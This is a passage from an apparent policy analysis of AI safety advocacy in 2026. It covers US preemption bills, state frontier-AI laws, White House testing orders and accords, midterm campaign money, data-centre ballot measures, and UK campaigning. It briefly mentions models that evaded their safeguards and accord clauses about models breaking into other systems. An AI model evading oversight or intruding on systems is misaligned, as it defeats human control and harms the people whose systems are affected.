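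The leaders of two campaign groups thought those duties were not worth the loss of state powers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it did not justify overriding the states. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court.

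Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still protect minors and set rules for businesses that use AI. Nine organisations praised the bill in a statement from Trahan's office.

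On 19 November Trahan proposed a further change that would make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep stricter laws and would lose only weaker ones. For example, if the federal law required developers to report a safety incident within 15 days, a state could keep a rule requiring a report within three days. The July text would probably have overridden that state rule.

The June advertisements and letter came before the July bill, so they may have contributed to its narrower preemption clause, as may criticism of the draft from members of both parties. The change to a floor came 16 days after Democrats won control of Congress, when Trahan had less need of Republican votes in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the new version. The election therefore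 better explains the November change than the campaign against preemption does, although the campaign had made clear which change its supporters wanted.

Industry, by contrast, wants a single standard. CCIA claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Schruers argued more convincingly at a conference in December that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it, and that a small firm may leave a state whose rules it cannot follow.

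Companies that strongly want a single set of national rules may accept federal duties to get it, which gives campaigners something to bargain with. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would override state laws only on subjects the bill regulates. An analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute favors broad preemption of state laws, but favors narrow preemption over none. A federal minimum that states could exceed would offer companies much less, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

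So the groups that refused the June draft have seen better terms proposed but have no federal law. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect an AI bill to be signed into law within a year, and any bill would also have to survive Trump's veto. One hopeful sign for campaigners is a new AI safety caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members and a Republican among its three leaders.

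### What the states enacted

States passed only a small share of the AI bills before them. By CCIA's count, legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%. The laws closest to safety campaigners' demands concern frontier AI and catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack:

- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.
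- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires similar plans but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates a state office to oversee them.
- Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. Nearly every legislator who voted supported the bill, including Republicans.

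Connecticut's SB 5, also from 2026, is a broader AI law. CCIA opposed it at a hearing in March and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, who had resisted earlier AI bills, signed it.

California offers some of the best evidence that safety groups can get a law passed. Outside groups there can formally sponsor a bill, which means proposing it and helping to write it, and Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors. The bill became law more than six months before Anthropic revealed Mythos and well before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither event can explain its passage.

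Advocates got California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act through the legislatures, but the sponsors had to accept weaker rules than they first sought to win the governors' signatures. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have exposed developers to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care against catastrophe. He then asked a panel of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed its emphasis on transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law and drop a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm.

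None of these four states had a government hostile to AI regulation, so their laws do not show that advocates can persuade one. Democrats governed all four and had little reason to fear a Republican president's disapproval. Hochul signed her bill about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, and Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed the president's threat by saying her state was "pretty independent". The state laws have still influenced Congress. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act covers much the same duties.

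### Colorado and Utah

Colorado scaled back its 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The Trump administration probably strengthened a retreat from Colorado's AI act that was already under way. Polis had doubts about the act from the start, and asked legislators to revise it when he signed it in 2024. Companies lobbied against it throughout. In August 2025, months before Trump's order singled out the act, legislators postponed it until the following June. No court had ruled on the lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department when Polis signed the replacement, but the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit can change minds.

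Its influence is much clearer in Utah, which Republicans control. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286, which used the same 10²⁶ threshold as California. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Those running chatbots with a million monthly users would also have needed a plan to protect children if minors were likely to use them. Employees who exposed problems could have sued over retaliation.

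A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia says he withdrew it and will bring it back.

The letter is a likely cause of HB 286's failure, since the bill had advanced easily before it. But Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and drops many bills for lack of time, so the bill might have failed anyway. The administration had said it would not target state laws protecting children, but that assurance apparently did not cover HB 286, which included child protection plans but also regulated frontier AI.

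The Utah case suggests that a president opposed to AI regulation has the most influence over states his own party runs. This matters to campaigners who hope to build Republican support starting in the states, because the officials who could give AI safety credibility on the right are also the ones a White House letter can hurt. Such a letter need not end their careers, however, as Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in a Republican primary four months later.

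### What the administration changed in 2026

Trump's own AI policy also changed during 2026, though he continued to oppose binding rules. Each step followed events that could explain it.

| Step | What it asks of AI companies | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Order on model testing, 2 June | Early access for the government, if they choose to give it | Mythos in April, the letter from Trump's allies in May |
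| National security memorandum, 6 June | Tested systems and no unapproved limits on their use, as a condition of government contracts | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, from February |
| White House accord, 29 September | Safety controls and audits, as a promise | The attack on Hugging Face in July, executives' calls for a slowdown in September |
| FTC investigation, autumn | Documents and testimony, which the FTC can demand | The same incidents |

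The June testing order is mostly about protecting the government's own computers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which frontier models the voluntary scheme covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The government gets its 30 days with such a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. They choose those partners together, with the aim of helping hospitals or banks, for example, fix weaknesses early.

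The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and the White House announced that they had met the 1 August deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

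The secrecy of the White House's AI review framework favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that these companies had read the rules, while the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Groups from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to publish the framework. Outsiders can't judge whether a test is demanding without seeing it, so campaigners would be unwise to count the framework as a safety measure just because it exists. The Cato Institute objects to the discretion the framework gives officials, which it argues the White House has already used arbitrarily.

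The September accord is public and covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. It also calls for companies to watch for models that break into other systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

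A company that breaks its promise under the accord faces no penalty. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord's text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The White House has since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Those deadlines will be the first test of whether the accord changes what companies do.

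### Whether advocates caused the change

New capabilities explain the June order better than advocacy does, since the order deals with the danger that Mythos revealed and officials were drafting it before Trump's allies published their letter. Steinhauser, whose job gives him reason to claim credit for his side, told the New York Times in February that the politics had shifted "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes the remark and also points to models that had evaded their safeguards. However, Steinhauser was speaking before Mythos, so he cannot have meant the order.

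Tech Policy Press describes two factions in the White House that disagreed about how to respond to Mythos. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, saw it as a national security emergency. Sacks, by then outside government, and his allies among investors saw it as a valuable American asset that needed protection from regulators. Companies also disagreed. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the order that Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop in May. The cut in government access from 90 days to 30 was a specific change in the direction the order's opponents wanted, but it is hard to find a line in the text that safety campaigners put there.

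In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conclude from the May episode that only Congress can provide a stable AI policy, because the president's policy depends on whom he spoke to last. They also say that this administration's policy on frontier AI goes no further than voluntary cooperation. Everything the administration has done since fits that description except the FTC's investigation, which enforces existing laws.

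Security incidents and public opinion probably both contributed to the September accord. Its clause about models breaking into other systems reads like a response to the attack on Hugging Face. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Trump also said that the executives had agreed to win over opponents of data centres by giving money to local schools or reducing energy costs. That is the most direct concession to public pressure in this record. The people who won it were mostly residents objecting to construction near their homes, and they had far more supporters than any AI safety group.

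The accord may also have been a way to avoid legislation. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Companies that could show they were policing themselves had a new argument against a law. If campaigners helped create the pressure that produced the accord, they may have made a law slightly harder to pass, at least until a signatory breaks the agreement.

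Advocates may have had more influence earlier, by helping to create institutions that officials later found useful. The federal centre that tests AI models began in 2023 as Biden's AI Safety Institute, an idea safety experts had supported. The Trump administration renamed it but did not close it, and in 2026 the centre signed agreements to test companies' models before release. The June order built on that arrangement but gave the decisive role to the National Security Agency, which would probably have taken an interest in Mythos even without a safety institute.

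Campaigners now have a formal opportunity to influence the administration. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman and one of the force's leaders, is investigating AI companies. But his agency has also proposed overriding state AI laws, and he has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. He would probably be more receptive to calls for stricter enforcement of existing law than for a new statute.

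## Public opinion, campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Brad Carson, who leads the largest campaign network in favour of AI rules, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's fight against regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Movements can win through voters only if people's worries about AI affect how they vote. Polls show that people are worried, but the evidence that they voted on those worries in 2026 is much weaker.

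### What voters think about AI

In an October 2026 survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, and National Law Review (2026) describes the support as broad and bipartisan. Earlier that year, 65% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (The New Republic, *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*). On election day, about six in ten voters said AI would do more to hurt society than help it (Boston 25 News, *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt*, 2026).

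Republicans share this unease, but less strongly. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 75% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates disliked leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 5% liked them. Among voters who preferred Republicans, 44% disliked them, 14% liked them and 42% had no view either way. Supporting a nearby data centre therefore displeases more of a Republican's voters than it pleases.

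The polls give less guidance on catastrophic risk. Someone who expects AI to hurt society may be thinking of lost jobs rather than loss of human control. One poll is more relevant, because about eight in ten Americans in it wanted the government to give priority to human control, but a person can want that without expecting a disaster or supporting a halt to development. The Center for AI Safety would like to see strong public demand for limits on AI development, but its *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* says it is unclear whether measures such as a pause would win broad support.

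### How much AI weighed in the vote

After the election, campaigners often cited a finding that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. Other polls suggest that AI decided few votes, but the figures are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is AI very important to your vote? (Pew, before the election) | 44% said yes, which put AI 11th of 16 issues |
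| Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor? (exit poll) | 56% said yes |
| Were they a crucial factor? (exit poll) | 23% said yes |
| Which one issue matters most? (exit poll) | The economy came first and the state of democracy second |

Voters could call any number of issues "major", and most chose several. In Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026), government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war with Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. AI and data centres came last of the five issues, at 56%. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many of the 56% were thinking only of a data centre being built near their home.

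The exit-poll figures come from one survey, which the polling firm SSRS ran for the Associated Press, CBS, NBC and others. They may look like several polls that agree, because news organisations publish them under their own names.

Even the 23% who called AI crucial may not have changed their votes because of it. Many were probably Democrats who would have opposed Trump's party anyway. In Pew's poll, 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who preferred Republicans. The gap was much wider on the environment and climate, at 66% to 15%. AI is not yet an issue that only one party's voters care about, so campaigners have some room to recruit Republicans.

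### The size of AI safety protests

Protest is one way to make people care more about an issue, but the protests whose electoral effects researchers have measured were much larger than PauseAI's, which are often very small. At least 440,000 people joined the Tea Party rallies, for example.

If AI protests drew 1,000 people across the United States on one day, they would shift the national vote by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, according to Dickens's pooled estimate from the rainfall studies. The effect may be even smaller, because a protest that leaves behind three volunteers in a town may not produce a lasting local group.

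The rainfall studies are not evidence that today's AI protests win votes, partly because of where the protests take place. A crowd of 1,000 in San Francisco would at best add votes in a district that Democrats win easily, and most people who protest outside Google DeepMind in London are not American voters.

Advertising reaches many more people than these protests do. A campaign group could test the effect of its ads by running them in randomly chosen areas and then surveying voters there and elsewhere. Without such a test, it is hard to know what both sides achieved with the large sums they spent in 2026.

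### Two campaign networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to help candidates who want light federal rules and to deter politicians from supporting strict ones. Its biggest donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to HR NEWS (2026), which drew on an analysis by The Intercept. The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, Fairshake spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and meant the spending as a warning to other politicians.

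Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, are former congressmen who founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency rules for frontier AI and opposes preemption of state laws. Each network has separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican candidates, and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

Published totals for the two sides vary a great deal.

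| Figures from | What they cover | For stricter rules | For lighter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, late June | Super PACs, from federal filings | Nearly $28 million | $22 million |
| The Intercept, 26 October | The two networks, general election only | $1.1 million | $7.4 million |
| Politico, after the election | Groups on each side | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| Bloomberg, after the election | The two networks | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |

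Fortune (2026) reports the first row, Ynet (2026) the third and NDTV Profit the fourth. The Intercept also found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. Adding the general-election figures gives roughly $35 million for Leading the Future and $24 million for Public First by late October.

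Bloomberg's totals are much higher. They include the final week and probably also issue advertising by the nonprofits and grants to other committees, which would not count as direct spending on candidates. Public First supplied its own figure. Politico's total for supporters of stricter rules probably includes independent groups. Its total for the industry may leave out most autumn spending, since it is very close to what Leading the Future spent on primaries.

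Fundraising totals are also hard to compare. Axios published *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) on 30 June. Less than three weeks later, its *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. The $80 million is the nonprofit's own count of everything it has raised, while the second article covered what super PACs had reported. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, but donors can withdraw commitments, and Brockman later cancelled a planned $25 million gift.

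Neither side's success rate is a good measure of the effect of its money. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that in the Texas primaries in March, Leading the Future spent $1.26 million on two Republicans who won outright, while all three of Public First's candidates there went to run-offs. A group that tries to change results has to accept more defeats than one that backs certain winners to look powerful.

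Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### Whether a company-funded campaign is civil society

Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million in two donations in 2026. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use the money to influence any candidate's election. Journalists had assumed otherwise after the first donation in February. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company disclosed the restriction only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

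The restriction may make less difference than it appears to. As tax rules are usually interpreted, a nonprofit of this kind must keep political activity below half of its spending, so each dollar of Anthropic's money that the group spends on public education allows it to spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections. Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. One of the group's advertisements said New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards, but did not tell them how to vote.

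Public First is only partly a civil-society group. Former politicians run it, and Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, but its largest known donor is a frontier AI company that competes with OpenAI, whose president funds the other network. Molly White, an independent researcher who criticises the technology industry, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

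Some campaigners accept the money reluctantly. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, told The New Republic he would prefer that none of these super PACs existed, but while they do, he wants some of the money to support regulation. Others in the movement have criticised the secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls for the pro-safety groups to name their donors, though it notes that Brockman's gifts in a "personal capacity" let OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms.

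Public First's record is weak evidence of what PauseAI or EPIC could achieve through elections, since neither has a donor of that size. It also shows that when a campaign for regulation takes a company's money, opponents can present it as another industry attempt to buy influence.

### Alex Bores and Doug Fiefia

Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, made AI safety central to his campaign in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while Public First's Democratic super PAC spent more than $13 million for him. A cryptocurrency executive's committee and a group backed by AI workers helped bring the total spent in his favour to over $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39% to 35%. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big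 AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

The primary was a poor test of AI safety as an issue. The retiring congressman and the governor endorsed Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg provided at least $10 million of support. Lasher also promised to back a national moratorium on data centres, so voters who worried about AI could choose either man.

It is unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April but lost by about four. The attacks brought him national attention and donations, which may have offset any damage. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate his defeat.

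After the race, OpenAI's employees objected strongly and Brockman cancelled his planned donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again. Losing the primary may have helped safety advocates a little by making it more embarrassing to fund the other side. But it also kept the author of one of the country's main frontier AI laws out of Congress. The two networks spent $21 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending on this seat.

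On the same day, Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary for the Utah state Senate, four months after the White House pressed him to drop his AI bill. He continued to defy the administration on AI safety and campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A Republican who attacks rich outsiders can oppose the administration's AI policy without attacking Trump.

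Few people vote in state primaries, and Fiefia's win does not show that he won because of his position on AI. But his win is more useful to campaigners who want Republican allies than another Democratic victory would be, because fear of losing a primary is one of the main reasons Republicans in safe seats follow the president.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters were clearest about data centres, with 76% saying in the exit poll that they would oppose one in their community. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict construction. The Center for AI Safety counts 44 of 45, probably because it was writing a week later and also included votes on new developments. Both counts should be read with care. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to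 rules about zoning and approval, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

Candidates noticed the mood. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign, Ynet reports from Politico's investigation. Several of the Democrats who used the issue won seats that Republicans had held:

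- In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate by beating Jon Husted, whom he had attacked for supporting tax breaks for data centres. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck.
- In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on construction and beat Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had wanted Texas to lead AI development, then announced during the campaign that the state would stop issuing permits.
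- In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham, despite more than $4 million of late spending for Graham by committees linked to Leading the Future.

These results do not show that AI safety won votes. Local campaigns against data centres focus on noise, water, pollution and electricity bills. Leicht's worry that a popular movement will produce laws irrelevant to catastrophic risk is partly justified, since a company that cannot build in Ohio can build in another state or country, and developers can improve models with better algorithms instead of more computers. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labour groups have more members and stronger lobbies.

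### Why Republicans lost

Most of the Republican losses probably had little to do with AI. Trump's approval in the early exit polls was 38%, the lowest for any president at a midterm election, according to CBS News (2026). Consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year, and the war with Iran had made petrol more expensive. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that about four in ten voters said they had used their vote for Congress to oppose Trump, while fewer than two in ten said they had used it to support him.

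The swing was also broad. Voters under 30 moved 35 points towards the Democrats compared with 2024, and even rural and small-town voters moved 11 points. A campaign about AI is unlikely to have moved so many kinds of voter, especially as both AI networks had largely stopped spending on candidates by the autumn, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Data centres could still have affected close races. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, and that these opponents still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Abbott's defeat is also hard to interpret, because voters may have thought his change of mind came too late or may have been voting on something else. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants politicians to take the issue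 seriously, doubts that an earlier change would have prevented the defeat.

Complaints about electricity bills are hard to separate from complaints about prices in general. Chris Johnson, a Republican strategist on energy, said data centres were not the most important issue but became part of the argument about affordability. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting". Researchers could test these claims by comparing the swing in places with a proposed data centre to the swing in similar places without one. A larger swing towards the Democrats in places with a proposed data centre would strengthen the case that opposition to data centres changed votes.

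Politicians' explanations for the result will influence what they do next, even if those explanations are wrong. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. Some Republicans have drawn a similar lesson. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, says in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) that the party's association with "runaway AI" did not help, although he thinks the Iran war mattered more. A senator who believes this association hurt the party may become more willing to support AI rules before 2028, so campaigners could benefit from the result even though AI did not decide the election.

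### What a Democratic Congress can do

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They can investigate the AI industry without Trump's consent, but to regulate it they need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

| Action | Votes required | Can Trump stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold hearings | None, since committee chairs can call them | No |
| Issue subpoenas | The chair's decision or a committee majority, depending on the rules | No, though the recipient can resist in court |
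| Block a bill overriding state AI laws | A majority in either chamber, or 41 senators | No |
| Pass taxes or spending under the budget rules | A simple majority in each chamber | Yes, by veto |
| Pass most other bills | A majority in the House; 60 senators to end debate, then a majority | Yes, by veto |
| Override a veto | Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber | No |

Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse now, but from January a committee could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to get their records and question their executives under oath. It could also ask officials for the White House's framework for testing models if that is still secret, although an administration can delay such requests for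 a long time. Hearings could produce the evidence that a later bill needs, though they would not bind developers themselves.

Democrats can also protect state laws simply by keeping preemption off the agenda, since Trump cannot veto a decision not to pass a bill.

New federal rules are much harder to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. A minority of senators could block a bill containing these measures by refusing to end debate, a practice called the filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome. The bill would also need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted.

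Bills passed under the budget rules can't be filibustered, but they can include only measures that mainly concern taxes and spending. Democrats could use the rules to pass a tax on data centres, for instance, but not a requirement to test models. Trump could veto the tax.

Congress could instead attach AI rules to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill or the bills that keep the government open. These bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, but a veto would hold up everything else in them. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for social media companies, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Many Republicans voted to override because they wanted the rest of the bill. If a future bill contained an AI clause, they might prefer to remove it before the bill reached him.

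Democrats are also divided. They have proposed licences for AI companies, bank-style charters, new legal liability and higher taxes. Both campaign networks have backed co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI. Public First helped Valerie Foushee through a close primary, and Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer.

The Cato Institute, which prefers light regulation, expects the threat of a veto to favour narrow bills. It suggests, for example, that the government should have to persuade a judge before shutting down a dangerous model. National Law Review considers bills on children's online safety and chip export controls the most likely to pass. Both already have support in both parties, and neither would require a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it.

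## Britain as a contrast: a reluctant government with few checks on it

American campaigners who fail to persuade the White House can still turn to state legislatures, the courts and, from January 2027, a Congress that the president's opponents control. British campaigners have fewer alternatives. A government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of Parliament's timetable. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot make ministers introduce one. The legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have much less freedom than American states to regulate AI companies.

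The same arrangement lets a British government that wants an AI law pass one, since no president can veto it. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. It had the votes and, on paper, differed little from the campaigners in ideology. Yet by early December 2026 the government had not even introduced a bill, which suggests that hostility like Trump's is not the main obstacle to AI rules.

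### Why the bill never appeared

The manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The commitment weakened within weeks. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. A draft was supposed to be ready by the end of that year, but some 20 months after the speech there was still no bill or consultation. The King's Speech of May 2026 covered cybersecurity, digital IDs and facial recognition, but again left out AI legislation, according to Jones's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). By then Keir Starmer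 was struggling to remain prime minister, and Andy Burnham replaced him in July.

One reported reason for the delay is pressure from Washington. Early in 2025, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned whether the delay was a response to Vance's and Musk's criticism of European regulation. If pressure from Washington did cause the delay, Trump slowed AI rules in a country where he has no formal power. But it cannot explain why Labour had already softened its wording in July 2024, when Biden was still president.

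LabourList blames "competing priorities" instead, and both explanations could be true. Legislating risked a quarrel with Washington, and few voters were likely to change sides over AI if ministers waited. That low electoral risk seems to have mattered more than Labour's agreement in principle with campaigners.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's staff write to politicians they do not know, ask for a meeting and explain why some experts think superintelligence could cause human extinction. They then ask the politician to sign a public statement. The most detailed account of the results is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Many of their figures come from ControlAI.

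The campaign started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three people briefing politicians. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office, and 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had therefore signed.

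Nearly half of the politicians who took a meeting and were not already supporters signed afterwards. This overstates how persuasive the briefings would be to other politicians, because those who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the e-mail. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 e-mails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Most of the recruiting therefore happened in private, as people who favour quiet work would expect, although ControlAI then wants its supporters to speak publicly.

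Politicians who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* commit to rather little. The statement notes experts' warnings about extinction, calls superintelligence a danger to national and global security, and says Britain should deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants or commit signatories to vote for any bill. A Labour MP who signs is asking the party to keep its own manifesto promise. Some supporters also want things that many safety campaigners would not want. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI.

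Fewer politicians have joined in when ControlAI has asked for more:

- In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency.
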